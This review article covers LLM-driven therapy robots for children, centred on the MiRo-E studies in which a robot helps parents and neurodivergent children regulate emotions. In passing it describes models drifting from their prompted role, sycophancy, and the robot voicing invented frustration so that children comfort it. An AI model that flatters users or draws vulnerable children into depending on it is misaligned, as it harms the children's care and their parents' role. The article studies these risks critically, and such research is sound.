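# Large language models in therapeutic social robots for children: prompts, roles and emotional support

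## How a language model becomes the voice of a therapy robot

A socially assistive robot helps people through social interaction, not physical work. It might show a child a movement to copy, take turns in a game or ask how somebody is feeling. Much of the research with children concerns autism therapy. *A Systematic Review of Research on Robot-Assisted Therapy for Children with Autism* (Alabdulkareem, Alhakbani and Al-Nafjan, 2022) covers 38 journal articles, 24 of them experimental. Fourteen dealt with social and emotional development, such as recognising which emotion fits a situation. Others trained imitation, turn-taking or joint attention (looking at the same thing as another person). Human-like robots were the most common, especially the commercial robot Nao, but seven studies used animal-like robots and five used toy-like ones.

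Some newer robots instead target emotion regulation, which means noticing, managing and expressing one's own emotions. Children learn much of this through co-regulation, in which another person, usually a parent, helps the child to calm down, name the feeling or try again. This is hard work, and Li, Schijve and colleagues (2026) point out in *Facilitating Co-regulation* that parents who struggle with their own feelings are less able to help with the child's. A robot that supports co-regulation therefore has to work with both parent and child at once. Researchers call the parent and child a dyad, and an exchange among parent, child and robot a triadic interaction.

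### Scripts, hidden operators and the case for a language model

Until recently, people supplied nearly all of a therapy robot's words, and many still write them in advance. *Yeah, I Can Play That* (2026) describes musical games with Pepper, a 120-centimetre humanoid robot, at a daycare centre in Lübeck. The researchers considered using a language model but chose a fixed procedure for their first sessions, with scripted lines for the robot and *yes* and *no* buttons on its tablet for the children's answers. A script has a great advantage with small children because an adult has read every line before a child hears it, but it works poorly when a child says something nobody planned for.

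The alternative was Wizard of Oz operation, in which a human secretly or remotely controls what the robot says and does. This lets a simple robot hold rich conversations. But Esteban, Baxter and colleagues (2017), in *How to Build a Supervised Autonomous System for Robot-Enhanced Therapy*, judged it unsustainable because it requires an extra person to run the robot and more hours of work after the session, since the robot keeps no record of how the child performed. The method is still used. For *Designing Robots to Support Parent-Child Connections* (2026), two experimenters set up a robot in the homes of six families and then controlled it from a vehicle outside.

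A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text that produces a reply to the text it receives. Designers who connect one to a robot hope that the robot can respond when a child departs from the planned conversation, and that operators will spend less time running it. *How Can Large Language Models Enable Better Socially Assistive Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), a short survey, argued for this approach in work with older adults, autistic children and people with mental health difficulties.

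Kim, Lee and Mutlu (2024), in *Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction*, had 32 adults do conversational tasks with GPT-3.5 as a text chat, as a voice and as a Pepper robot. People preferred the robot for tasks that called for connection or deliberation, but liked it less when its answers were long-winded or illogical, or when talking to it made them anxious. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction*, found 86 studies up to July 2025 that tested LLM robots with users of any age, heavily concentrated in 2024 and 2025. They describe a move from fixed dialogue trees to speech composed on the spot, and call the research largely exploratory, with set-ups and measures that vary widely between studies.

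### One spoken turn

Suppose a child and a parent are building a LEGO model under a time limit, with a small robot on the table between them, and the child says, "This is too hard." The steps that follow show how MiRo-E, a robot with movable ears and a wagging tail, responds. A group at Eindhoven University of Technology gave MiRo-E a language model, first in a pilot described in *Towards Emotion Co-regulation with LLM-powered Socially Assistive Robots* (Li, Schijve and colleagues, 2025), and then in the 2026 follow-up.

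The microphone picks up sound all the time, so a voice activity detector separates speech from everything else. A second program, in this case OpenAI's Whisper, turns the speech into text. The language model receives only this text, which is the same whether a child sobs a sentence or groans it with a grin.

Whisper may also get words wrong, far more often with children than with adults. Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions*, tuned it on recordings of clinical interviews and counted every word that was wrong, missing, added or attributed to the other speaker. The larger version of Whisper made about 35 errors per 100 words for children and 8 for adults. For children with more severe autistic behaviour, it made around 40. An untuned pipeline built on the same recogniser made about 96 errors per 100 words, averaged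 over children and adults. The children therapy robots are built for are therefore among those whose speech the system is most likely to transcribe incorrectly.

When a parent is present, the system also has to work out who spoke. Whisper does not label speakers, so the language model in the 2026 version of MiRo-E had to infer the speaker from context. When parent and child talked at the same time, the model received their words as one merged input.

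Next, the system assembles the text that the language model will receive. The system prompt comes first. It contains standing instructions, written before the conversation, that set the model's role, tone and limits. The conversation so far comes next, followed by the new line, "This is too hard." The model produces a reply as text, perhaps a sentence or two, and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud.

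In the 2026 version, the language model also directs the robot's body. It outputs a behaviour code along with its words, and a separate program translates the code into movement, sound and light. The code for sadness makes the robot lower its gaze, back away and sigh softly. Some reactions bypass the language model. When the touch sensors detect stroking, for example, the robot goes straight into its happy display.

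All these steps have to happen fast, because people in ordinary conversation take turns within about 300 milliseconds. Li and colleagues found it hard to reach that speed with a capable model on local hardware. Their 2025 robot ran a very small model, LLaMA 3.2-1B, on local workstations because data protection rules barred them from sending the families' speech directly to web services. For the follow-up, they used cloud services and GPT-4o because they lacked strong local machines and wanted quick replies. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones are far more capable, so a clumsy answer from either robot is weak evidence of how a current model would respond.

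Privacy and speed still conflict, though some of the processing can now be done on a device in the room. In *Adapting Whisper for Lightweight and Efficient Automatic Speech Recognition of Children*, Dutta, Chandupatla and Hansen (2025) got a version of Whisper tuned on children's speech to run on a Raspberry Pi, a very small and cheap computer, with a word error rate of about 16 per cent. This covers only speech recognition, so designers still have to decide where to run the language model.

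### What the system prompt changes

The child never hears the system prompt, but it affects every reply. Consider this invented prompt: "You are a robot that helps parents. When the child is frustrated, name the feeling in a few words and point the child back to the parent. Use one or two short sentences." If the child says "This is too hard", a model with these instructions might reply, "That sounds frustrating. Shall we ask Dad to look at this bit with you?"

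The second prompt is "You are Pip, the child's best friend, and you are building too. Be funny and share your own feelings." The robot might now answer the same complaint with "It's hard for me too! My ears have gone all droopy. Will you stroke me while we have a rest?"

The child, the microphone and the model are the same in both cases, but one reply sends the child to an adult, while the other keeps the child with the robot and gives them the small task of comforting it. Pip is only slightly exaggerated, since one of the 2025 MiRo-E prompts told the model to invite the child to cheer the robot up by petting its back.

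The name, manner and role given in the prompt make up the robot's persona, and designers have tried many personas. Wang and colleagues collected studies in which researchers wrote personality traits into the model's instructions. In one, a "cheerfully ironic" tone made the robot seem warmer.

Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati argue in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) that a prompt cannot guarantee the behaviour it specifies. Small changes in wording can produce quite different replies, and a model may drift from its role over many turns. They give the example of a support agent that is instructed to recommend professional help when a risk of self-harm emerges, but may fail to do so consistently when the signs build up gradually. Another risk is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or tell them what they want to hear. *TD-DPO*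 (2026) describes it as a danger that earlier work on LLMs in autism intervention had not considered.

### Supporter, facilitator, companion

The first invented robot is a supporter, which backs up the adult caring for the child. Pip is a companion, a friend who shares the situation. A facilitator leads an exercise or conversation between the people present. It might respond to "This is too hard" by asking everyone to put down the bricks and take three slow breaths together. One robot can switch between these roles, and Li and colleagues described MiRo-E in all three after a single pilot.

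The choice of role matters because each role directs the child's attention to something different. Rohlfing, Altvater-Mackensen and colleagues (2022) write in *Social/dialogical roles of social robots in supporting children's learning of language* that a robot offering emotional support in lessons should not become the child's main focus. A companion robot comes close to inviting that focus. *Beyond Chat* (2025), a framework for LLMs in supportive roles, defines the companion by emotional presence, empathy and a sense of connection, and calls for boundaries that prevent over-dependence. According to the framework, the risks are greatest when a system blurs the line between artificial and human relationships or fails to keep conversation safe.

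A robot has an assigned role and a perceived role, though people often speak of them as one. The assigned role is the one its designers give it. They write some version of it into the prompt, which may include more or less than they intended, and the model receives only that version. The perceived role is the one the child or parent believes the robot plays.

In both Eindhoven studies, the role described in the prompt differed from the role the children saw. The 2025 prompts mostly described a robot that supports co-regulation. The researchers introduced it to families as a companion for managing stress, and both children said afterwards that they saw it as a friend, not a therapist. In the follow-up, the prompt cast MiRo-E as a workshop facilitator, but parents tended to see a mediator and children mainly a peer companion. The children's view may reflect the jokes and confessions that the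 prompts asked for, but also the robot's animal body, the petting and, in the first study, the way the researchers introduced it. Neither study changed one of these factors while keeping the rest constant, so the effect of the prompt alone is unknown.

Children may lean towards friendship regardless of the prompt. Rohlfing and colleagues argue that a role emerges from what each side does in the interaction, and they note that children, especially younger ones, tend to treat robots as peers. A prompt can strengthen this tendency. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026), a review of systems that mostly lack a robot's body, lists human-like personas and supportive companionship among four factors that lead children to respond to a chatbot as if it were human.

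Adults who work with vulnerable children seem alert to this. *Designing Social Robots for Inclusive Child Wellbeing Assessment* (2026) reports on focus groups with people from communities that support children with developmental language disorder or experience of forced migration. Participants wanted the robot's role and capabilities made clear before anyone designed the conversation, and they wanted it to complement human care, not replace it. They also warned that a child can quite quickly come to trust a robot a great deal.

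### Supervised autonomy

Letting a person overrule the robot is an older safeguard than prompting. In 2017, Esteban and colleagues described supervised autonomy, in which the robot acts by itself within goals set by a human, who watches and can step in. They thought full autonomy was unrealistic at the time. They also thought it was undesirable, because every action in a therapy session has to suit the goal of the therapy and the state of the child, and no robot would choose correctly every time. They said the supervisor should be able to override each action before the robot carries it out.

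In *Interprofessional and Agile Development of Mobirobot* (2026), physiotherapists needed to be able to pause, stop and resume the robot's exercises. Children with social anxiety liked being alone with the robot and disliked a visible camera, so their therapists watched through a window in the door.

Generated speech makes the 2017 standard hard to meet. A therapist can learn a scripted robot's short list of possible next actions and block them, but a language model composes a new sentence each time. To veto that sentence, a supervisor has to read it before the robot says it, in the fraction of a second that engineers are trying to cut from the robot's response time.

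In the 2025 MiRo-E system, researchers watched remotely and decided when the robot should speak and which prompt it should use, while the model supplied the words, so the timing was still Wizard of Oz. In the 2026 MiRo-E system, the model ran the conversation for a whole session, and an operator could pause it, filter out unsuitable replies or move the session on. A researcher watched throughout in both systems, so neither had yet saved the operator time that designers hope to save.

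## A robot that helps parent and child through a stressful task

In the first Eindhoven study, MiRo-E sat on a table between a parent and a child who were trying to finish a LEGO model before a timer ran out. Li and colleagues published this pilot in robotics conference proceedings in November 2025. They believed theirs was the first LLM robot built to help parents and neurodivergent children regulate their emotions together. Neurodivergent children have brains that work differently from most, for example because they are autistic or have attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

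The participants were a mother and her 10-year-old daughter, who has ADHD, and a father and his 10-year-old autistic daughter. The researchers found both families through personal networks. All four had to speak English well, and the speech recogniser transcribed only English.

### A task designed to cause stress

Each family played two rounds of 15 minutes. In the first round, the parent held the instruction booklet but could not touch the bricks, while the daughter built the model without seeing the booklet. They swapped jobs in the second round. Li and colleagues chose models made for children two years younger, so the building was fairly easy. The hard part was describing a brick and its place to someone who could not see the picture, while a large screen showed the time running out. The family could win the model by completing it.

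Psychologists use LEGO tasks like this to study how parents and children work together, because they resemble everyday family activities. Both families reported feeling stressed in both rounds, and the girls found it harder in the second round, when they had to give the instructions.

The timer stopped whenever anyone interacted with the robot, and the families knew this beforehand. Otherwise, the robot's interruptions to calm them down would have taken away building time and might have made the stress worse. But the rule also meant that every conversation with MiRo-E gave the families a break from the time pressure.

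The families had some time to talk to the robot and touch it before the first round. The researchers then left the room and watched remotely. After the second round, they interviewed each parent and child together.

### Who decided when the robot spoke

MiRo-E was in standby mode for most of the task. It closed its eyes and drooped its head as if it were slowly falling asleep. The language model was off, so the robot could not answer anyone.

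The robot stayed on standby until a researcher activated it. The researcher watched for stressful behaviours that the team had listed in advance using the Dyadic Parent-Child Interaction Coding System, a scheme for labelling what parents and children do and say to each other. When the researcher saw one, they triggered the matching intervention, which consisted of a prompt for the language model and a set of programmed movements. The model then talked with the family until the intervention was over, and the robot went back to standby.

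The team's local model, LLaMA 3.2-1B, has about one billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. This was tiny even by 2025 standards, so the system relied heavily on the prompt and the human operator.

MiRo-E changed from a breathing coach into a sad animal that wanted petting because a researcher watched the family, judged what was going wrong and selected another prompt. The language model generated the robot's words, but the researchers decided whether a family needed a joke, an exercise or no robot at all. Li and colleagues therefore overstate the model's part when they write that it enabled MiRo-E to adapt its perceived role to the emotional needs of parents and children, whereas earlier therapy robots typically had one fixed role.

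A robot that made this decision by itself would have to tell a heated argument from a noisy but happy one, using only its cameras and microphones. Li and colleagues suggest that future versions could detect emotions with a camera or body sensors, but they did not test this in the pilot.

### The five interventions

The five prompts are three to five sentences long. Each describes MiRo-E as a social robot that supports emotion regulation or co-regulation, mentions the timed LEGO game and specifies short replies. They differ in whom the robot should help and what it should get that person to do.

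When parent and child argued or had another stressful exchange, the researcher could start the breathing exercise. The prompt describes both as frustrated and instructs the model to guide them through deep breathing together, always ending with "an action point". Parent and child get the same instructions, so the robot acts as a facilitator for both. MiRo-E moves its head slowly up and down in time with a light on its back, as if breathing deeply too. The family can follow the light even if the model explains the exercise badly.

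The touch intervention was for stress that had become physical, for instance when one person tried to control the other's body during the building. The prompt gives different instructions for parent and child, so the robot acts as a supporter to one and a companion to the other within a few sentences. The model should explain to the parent how touch can help a child, and encourage the parent to comfort the child with a gentle touch. With the child, it should use jokes and simple language, and invite the child to cheer the robot up by petting its back. MiRo-E starts with half-open eyes and a lowered head, as if sad. When it detects a touch, it blinks and slowly turns its head, ears and body to show enjoyment.

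The MiRo-E prompt needs more care than the others because it recommends touch just after a physical conflict and does not tell the model to suggest asking the child first. In *Tips for effective communication with autistic pupils*, a guide for school staff on the National Autistic Society's website, Butler (2022) warns that autistic people can find unwanted or unexpected touch painful and says that adults should never insist on it. Petting the robot is less of a problem, since the child decides whether to do it and when to stop.

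Another intervention encouraged positive reinforcement, which here means praise for progress and effort. The researcher could start it when the child got stuck or made progress. The prompt instructs the model to encourage the parent to acknowledge what the child has achieved. The model should also give the parent a concrete example of good praise and end its reply with a question or a practical suggestion. After the conversation, MiRo-E raises its head, lights up its back and slowly turns its ears and body from side to side. The robot's role here is strictly that of a supporter, because the child is supposed to hear the praise from her parent.

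Emotion validation was meant for moments when either person expressed negative thoughts, or when the parent was struggling to manage their own stress or the child's. Validation means telling a person that their feelings are understood and accepted. But the prompt asks the model to validate only the parent, by acknowledging their emotions and efforts. It should guide the child to recognise and reflect on her negative emotions. Every reply must end with a question that encourages more reflection. If the model follows these instructions literally, it tells the parent that their stress makes sense but asks the child, who may be just as upset, to explain hers. MiRo-E turns its head until it detects a face, then keeps eye contact, blinks and slowly wags its tail.

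The last intervention, refocusing, was for a child who could not concentrate on the game. The prompt is only about the child. The model should use practical strategies and some light humour to bring her back to the task, while MiRo-E raises its head and blinks slowly to look attentive. Only this one of the five prompts mentions neurodivergence.

None of the MiRo-E prompts includes the girl's name, age or diagnosis. The two families' daughters had different diagnoses, but the same set of prompts was used for both, so any adjustment to the individual girl had to come from the conversation or from the researcher's choice of intervention. The prompt was more personal in *ASD-Chat* (Deng, Lai and colleagues, 2024), where a talking lion on a screen held conversations with 12 autistic children aged 4 to 11. It starts with the child's age, gender and nickname, followed by things the child likes,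 such as favourite foods. It also includes an instruction to avoid knowledge beyond the child's age group.

### What the parents took from it

The clearest change was that, after MiRo-E had led the breathing exercise, the mother and both girls took deep breaths when they felt stressed without the robot prompting them. The researchers could see this on the recordings, which makes it better evidence than a compliment in an interview. However, the recordings cover only one afternoon's game, and the researchers did not follow up to see whether anyone was still doing it a week later.

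Both parents also said the robot made them feel noticed. When it acknowledged the father's stress, he replied, "Finally, you notice me!" A robot for children can easily treat the parent as an assistant, and Li and colleagues argue that designers often overlook what parents need. Both parents said the interventions made them pay more attention to their daughters' feelings and less to finishing the model. The mother asked her daughter how stressed she was and suggested a break. The father said he had started giving more praise and affectionate encouragement.

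MiRo-E often opened with a question such as "How are you feeling right now?", and the families answered with both a feeling and a reason for it. Li and colleagues count this as greater awareness of stress. But one mother answered, with her daughter sitting across the table, that she was stressed because her daughter wasn't helping her. A good therapist would know how to turn that complaint into something useful for both of them, but none of the five prompts includes instructions for when one family member blames the other. A model that simply validates the mother's feelings could seem to take her side.

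The parents also had to support the robot. When the girls missed a cue from MiRo-E, the parents usually explained its question or request. The father told his daughter that she had made MiRo happy and that it was dancing, and she then petted it for a while longer. Parent and child shared warm moments over the robot, but some of the social skill in the conversation came from the parents, who interpreted the robot for their children.

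### A friend that the children looked after

Children described robots as friends before language models arrived, so the jokes in the prompts may not explain why the girls saw MiRo-E as a friend and not a therapist. *Designing a Socially Assistive Robot for Long-Term In-Home Use for Children* (2020) reports on autistic children who had a robot called Kiwi at home that played games with them. Several described it as a friend, and one girl thought that Kiwi liked her too. Another child wanted nothing to do with it and said "No Kiwi." *Exploring the Effects of a Social Robot's Speech Entrainment and Backstory* found that young children placed a robot named Tega somewhere between a friend, a pet and an authority figure. They generally felt as close to it as to a pet, a favourite toy or a parent, but not quite as close as to their best friend.

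The girls in Eindhoven had a robot to comfort, which may have strengthened the friendship. During the touch intervention, MiRo-E expressed stress and asked for petting. The mother felt sorry for it and encouraged her daughter to pet it. The autistic girl apologised, "Sorry, Miro, I know you're stressed, but we have to finish the game." *Exploring Children's Preferences for Taking Care of a Social Robot* (2022), a very small experiment, suggests that such care can increase attachment. Children who did caretaking tasks designed to build a connection rated their closeness to the robot at 4 on average, compared with 2.6 for children whose tasks were more practical.

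Li and colleagues interpret the girls' concern as empathy and say that the families appreciated MiRo-E most when it acknowledged and shared their stress. They may be right, and petting an animal-like robot can be a pleasant break. But the girl who apologised was already under time pressure, and she also felt she had to excuse herself to a machine for not attending to its simulated stress. Whether that calms a child or gives her another worry probably depends on the child, so an observer would have to look for both.

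The girls also comforted the robot even when this was not part of the prompt. During emotion validation, MiRo-E told both girls about its own frustration, and both petted it without being invited to. Nothing in the validation prompt gives the robot feelings. The small model may have invented the frustration or picked it up from earlier in the conversation, since the system passed it the whole history. Either way, the robot had gone from helping with the child's emotions to presenting its own.

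Both girls went to the robot for help when they were struggling. The girl with ADHD said the task was too difficult and asked MiRo-E to help her. The autistic girl, whose father was sitting at the same table, tried to wake it from standby by saying, "Miro, can you talk to me? I am stressed." This is an awkward result for a robot meant to help parents help their children, although it could also mean that she had learned to say when she needed support, which is part of emotion regulation.

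Her request also came while the language model was off, so it could only get an answer if a researcher noticed it and started an intervention. Standby kept the robot from talking all the time, but a stressed child could think her robot friend was ignoring her. A safer design might always keep a very simple response available, such as a line that directs the child to her parent.

MiRo-E also got in the way of the task. When the mother and her daughter were concentrating, they told it to wait or ignored it. The autistic girl found it distracting even when it was pretending to sleep, and her father had to draw her back to the LEGO. But once, when the girl with ADHD was close to an emotional meltdown, MiRo-E drew her attention away from the task, which Li and colleagues say helped prevent her distress from escalating.

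### Confusion over who is speaking

During the praise intervention, MiRo-E tried to talk to the father, but his daughter answered first. The robot carried on as if it were still speaking to him. This error was almost inevitable, because the prompt told the model to advise a parent and Whisper, the speech recogniser, transcribed the girl's reply without identifying the speaker. The families, in turn, could not always tell which of them the robot was addressing.

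Engineers can now solve much of this problem. Xu and colleagues trained a version of Whisper to label each speaker as child or adult while it transcribes. On the clinical interviews, it assigned about 1 word in 100 to the wrong speaker, compared with almost 10 in 100 for the untuned pipeline. Children's and adults' voices differ in pitch and other ways, so a parent and a young child are easier to separate than two adults. However, the researchers left overlapping speech out of training and testing, and a parent and child doing a timed task will often talk over each other.

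Better microphones would help with that. *Human-robot conversation with multiple participants in noisy public spaces* (2026) describes two common solutions. Each speaker can have a separate microphone, or the robot can use a microphone array, a group of microphones whose combined signal lets software pick out the current speaker. In the LEGO task, the robot had to tell apart only two people, who sat in fixed places, so a small microphone on each would probably have solved most of the problem.

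Even with a perfectly labelled transcript, the robot would still have to work out whether a remark was meant for it. This matters in a task where the parent and child mainly need to talk to each other. *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026) tested three recent models in a virtual environment, where each had to reply or stay silent. On 880 turns with a clear addressee, two of the models chose correctly 99.5 and 98.6 per cent of the time. The third answered 61.9 per cent of the remarks that were clearly for somebody else, so it would have constantly interrupted the instructions in the LEGO game. The choice of model matters here as much as the prompt, and designers who want to replace the human trigger should test for this fault before families use the robot.

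### Slow replies and a child who needs time

Li and colleagues suggested getting quicker replies from a capable model by sending the speech to a private cloud, training a small model for emotion regulation, or streaming the reply so the robot starts speaking before the model finishes generating it. The robot and the family also sometimes talked at the same time, because MiRo-E could not listen while speaking.

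In *ELLA*, Antony, Cao and colleagues (2026) took a storytelling robot into the homes of children aged 4 to 6. In the first workshops, the robot needed about 10 seconds to reply, and the children talked over it, missed their turns, became visibly frustrated or lost interest. To shorten the wait, the team then used a faster way of detecting when a child had finished speaking and had the robot start its reply in short chunks of audio.

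Shorter delays matter too. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), 54 people in virtual reality talked to characters that took 1.5 to 6.5 seconds to answer. Longer delays made the characters seem less competent and people less willing to talk to them again. About 61 per cent named one of the slowest characters as the one they disliked.

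*Calling for Backup* (2026) examined how children reacted when a robot repeatedly told them that it did not understand. They became less engaged with each failure, and some looked for the researcher, stood up or left the room. A parent at the table can repair such a failure, as the parents in Eindhoven did. The system can also help. When ASD-Chat's recogniser detects speech but cannot transcribe it, the system sends the language model a note reporting the failure and the approximate length of the speech. The model can then ask the child to repeat the sentence instead of inventing an answer.

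The robot has to reply quickly without rushing the child. Butler recommends giving autistic pupils at least 10 seconds to process what someone has said before saying anything more. If a robot rephrases its question after three seconds of silence, the child may have to start processing again. Antony and colleagues' robot waits up to 10 seconds for a child to begin speaking. Once the child has started, it takes 1.5 seconds of silence as the end of the turn, or less if the software classifies the sentence as complete. The same timing would suit MiRo-E, perhaps with longer pauses for some children.

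### Should the robot end with a question or an instruction?

After the pilot, Li and colleagues advised that prompts for autistic children should end with a clear instruction, not a question. They say autistic children often respond better to direct instructions than to open-ended questions, and that an instruction helps them stay focused. For example, "What is making you feel that way?" might become "Show Dad the brick you are looking for."

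Their own emotion validation prompt, by contrast, required a question at the end of every reply. They did not compare replies with and without a closing question, which would have been hard with only one autistic child. They cite ASD-Chat for the advice, but that system is built around questions. Deng and colleagues tell the model to ask one question at a time. As the conversation continues, they restrict it to questions about what, who and where, and exclude why, how and when. They reason that a child can picture the answer to "What does a rabbit eat?", whereas "why" requires more abstract thinking. Their design supports asking concrete questions one at a time rather than avoiding questions.

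Butler similarly advises school staff to ask few questions, make them direct and avoid open-ended ones such as "How was your day?" When a question involves a choice, a few fixed options may help. Butler also recommends telling pupils what to do instead of what not to do, so instructions can be useful too.

A blanket rule against questions could lead designers to underestimate autistic children. Before the interviews with autistic adolescents for *Autism Voices*, parents advised the researchers not to ask about emotions, saying their children would not understand the questions. Most of the adolescents could answer them and describe what made them sad, angry, stressed or happy. They found negatives and questions beginning with words like "what" and "why" harder, while picture cards and written words made questions easier. The autistic girl in the pilot told MiRo-E, without being asked, that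 she was stressed.

Giving too many instructions also has drawbacks. *Evaluating Teacher Language Within General and Special Education Classrooms Serving Elementary Students* found that 69 per cent of what special education teachers said was directives and closed questions to individual students. The article cites earlier research in which directive language tended to be intrusive and reduced children's active engagement in class. *Getting acquainted*, which deals with how children and robots form relationships, argues that a robot that asks only closed questions moves away from friendship and towards a power relationship, because the child has less say over what to share. A MiRo-E that finished every reply with an instruction might therefore seem less like a friend and more like another teacher.

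The purpose of the intervention seems a better guide to how the robot should speak than the diagnosis alone. An instruction suits the breathing exercise, where the child has to do something. If the aim is to help her recognise a feeling, she needs a chance to name it herself. "Are you cross, or tired?" gives her that chance without making her come up with an answer unaided. Her parents will know whether even that question is too much when she is upset, so the prompt should have space for that information.

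### Did the robot have a positive impact?

Li and colleagues conclude that MiRo-E improved co-regulation and how the families interacted, but the pilot is too weak to show that the robot caused these changes. It had no comparison group and no round without the robot, so it is unclear how often these parents would have offered praise or suggested a break anyway. They may also have become better at the task, or more relaxed about it, during the session.

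The most obvious alternative explanation is that stopping the clock helped, rather than the robot itself. The mother repeatedly encouraged her daughter to take breaks with MiRo-E, and a break may have been what they needed. When the girl came close to a meltdown, the robot's intervention gave her something else to look at and also took away the time pressure. A card on the table saying "Stop the clock and breathe together" might have worked as well, or less well, since a child may be more willing to stop for a robot that wags its tail. Finding out would require comparing the two.

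How the families were recruited adds to the doubt, because people who know the researchers, or know someone who does, may want the robot to succeed and describe it more favourably afterwards. The researchers had also introduced MiRo-E as a companion for managing stress, so the families had an idea of what it was supposed to do. Each girl answered the interview questions with her parent beside her. Two authors coded the transcripts independently and took disagreements to an experienced third analyst, which makes the coding more consistent but cannot correct for what the families chose to say.

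The evidence of failures is more convincing than the evidence of benefits, because a single case can show that a failure is possible. The speaker problem became clear when one child answered in her father's place, and the need for a better standby response when another tried to wake a sleeping robot. Showing a benefit requires a comparison with what would have happened without the robot. A fair test would give every family the same number of breaks with the clock stopped and vary only whether they spent them with no activity, a printed exercise, a scripted MiRo-E or a MiRo-E with a language model. The 2026 follow-up did not use a stressful task, and Li and colleagues were still planning a larger study to measure the robot's effect on parents and children under stress.

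## A robot that leads a family session in six stages

In March 2026, Li and colleagues published a follow-up in which MiRo-E led a parent and child through a planned workshop on emotion regulation, from greeting to goodbye. Unlike in the earlier study, there was no LEGO, no timer and no researcher picking a prompt for each stressful moment. One system prompt set the robot's character for the whole session, and each of the six stages added its own goal.

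### The therapies behind the workshop

The content comes from four established programmes for families. In Parent-Child Interaction Therapy, a therapist coaches the parent during play with the child. Tuning in to Kids teaches parents to notice and talk about their children's emotions. The Positive Parenting Program focuses on handling children's behaviour. Child-Parent Psychotherapy treats a young child together with a parent, often after something frightening such as violence at home.

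Li and colleagues took five strategies from these programmes. The parent should recognise and validate the child's feelings, and should manage their own feelings so that the child sees someone staying calm. The child should get encouragement for using coping techniques such as deep breathing. Families also need basic knowledge about negative emotions, and structured practice with feedback.

Research supports the programmes, but that evidence does not apply to the robot. Trained people deliver them, usually over many sessions with each family, whereas MiRo-E had one session. The studies that Li and colleagues cite for Tuning in to Kids and Child-Parent Psychotherapy also involved preschool children, while the children who met the robot were aged 6 to 12.

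### One persona and six goals

The system prompt gives MiRo the role of a rabbit-like robot "facilitating a parent-child emotion regulation workshop" and sets a "consistently empathetic and vulnerable" tone. With the child, MiRo should be humorous, tell jokes and use simple, concrete language. With the parent, it should acknowledge their efforts, respond gently when they struggle and validate their emotions.

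Each stage prompt is a sentence or two long. The first tells the model to introduce itself warmly and put the family at ease. MiRo-E also demonstrates its movements in this stage, partly so that the novelty wears off before anyone has to talk about feelings.

The next stage is emotion reflection, in which parent and child take turns describing a recent negative emotion. The model validates what they say and asks open-ended questions. After the pilot, Li and colleagues advised against open-ended questions for autistic children, but they do not describe any child in the follow-up as autistic. Giving the parent a turn is a good idea because the child hears an adult put a bad feeling into words, but it is also risky because that feeling may well be about the child.

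In the third stage, the robot explains to the child what emotion regulation is and why it matters, and shows the parent how to help the child work through a feeling. The family then tries a technique together, such as deep breathing or soothing touch, while the model gives instructions one step at a time. In the fifth stage, it goes over the main points and asks when the family could use the techniques in real life. The session ends with a warm goodbye.

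This arrangement is easier to maintain than the pilot's five separate prompts, each of which described the robot again. A therapist could replace the breathing exercise by editing one sentence, without changing the robot's character. The drawback is that the character instructions apply throughout, so the model is told to be vulnerable when it explains a breathing technique as well as when a child describes something sad.

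The two speaking styles are also less separate in a session than in the prompt. If the model misidentifies the speaker, it could joke with a worried parent. Even when it guesses correctly, parent and child both hear everything it says. The jokes won't harm the parent, but the child also hears the robot sympathise with the parent about how hard things have been. A more careful prompt would ask the model to praise the parent's effort without making the child sound like a burden.

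### Matching movement to speech

The model can choose from six behaviour codes, each with its own display.

| Code | What MiRo-E does | Intended purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | Raises its head, turns its ears and lights up its back | Show positive feeling and build rapport |
| Sad | Lowers its gaze, backs away and sighs softly | Mirror distress and encourage empathy |
| Celebration | Spins, flashes its lights and plays cheerful sounds | Reward progress |
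| Confused | Tilts its head and makes questioning sounds | Get the family to say more |
| Focusing | Follows a face and slowly wags its tail | Signal that it is listening |
| Sleepy | Closes its eyes and droops its head | Mark a pause or the end |

The model picks the code from the transcript alone, so a crying child who says "I'm fine" could get a cheerful display. The sensors work in parallel, so a detected face sets off the focusing display whatever the conversation is about.

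In *Multimodal interaction with an animal-like robot companion with conversational abilities* (2025), another team linked a language model to MiRo-E's own control system and to perception software, and argued that speech has to fit the robot's emotional signals. A mismatch could hurt a child. For example, if a child manages to talk about being bullied and the model treats this as progress, it could produce the right words but add the celebration code, which would make MiRo-E spin and flash just after the child has said something painful.

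### The test with six families

Six parent-child pairs tried the workshop in a laboratory. The researchers again found the families through personal networks, and the children were almost 9 on average. The researchers watched remotely, kept logs of the sessions and interviewed the families with questions based on established scales for engagement and trust.

The operator never had to step in because of an inappropriate reply, which is encouraging, but six sessions are too few to show that such replies are rare. If 39 per cent of all sessions contained one, six in a row without any would still happen about 5 per cent of the time (0.61 to the power of 6). The result therefore rules out little beyond a robot that replies inappropriately in most sessions. Li and colleagues also do not define "inappropriate", and mediocre parenting advice would probably not have counted.

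Parents liked suggestions that fitted their situation. In one case, the robot validated the stress of changing schools. A scripted robot could do this only if someone had written a line about changing schools, or a sympathetic phrase general enough to fit any problem. Parents also valued that the robot acknowledged their efforts, as they had in the pilot.

Some sessions became three-way conversations. In others, the child talked to MiRo-E while the parent watched or acted as a go-between. Li and colleagues suggest that the family's existing relationship and the personalities involved affect how they take part. Parents may also take the chance to sit back. In Utrecht University's *A robot as a buddy in healthcare?*, parents tended to step back a little when their child interacted with a robot before a vaccination. This hardly matters when the robot is distracting a nervous child for a few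 minutes, but a parent who only watches a workshop meant to teach parents to calm their children misses the practice. The prompt could instruct the model to give the next turn to anyone who has been silent for a while.

### Why parents and children saw different robots

Parents tended to see the robot as a mediator or "psychologist-friend", while children mainly saw it as a peer. The wording of the prompt accounts for some of this difference, because the robot uses jokes and simple language with the child and offers the parent validation and coaching. If people judge the robot by how it treats them, both descriptions can be accurate.

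The family also never reads the word "facilitating", so they have to work out the robot's role from what they see and hear. An adult knows what a workshop is and has probably met someone who runs one, while a seven-year-old sees a small animal that tells jokes and enjoys being stroked.

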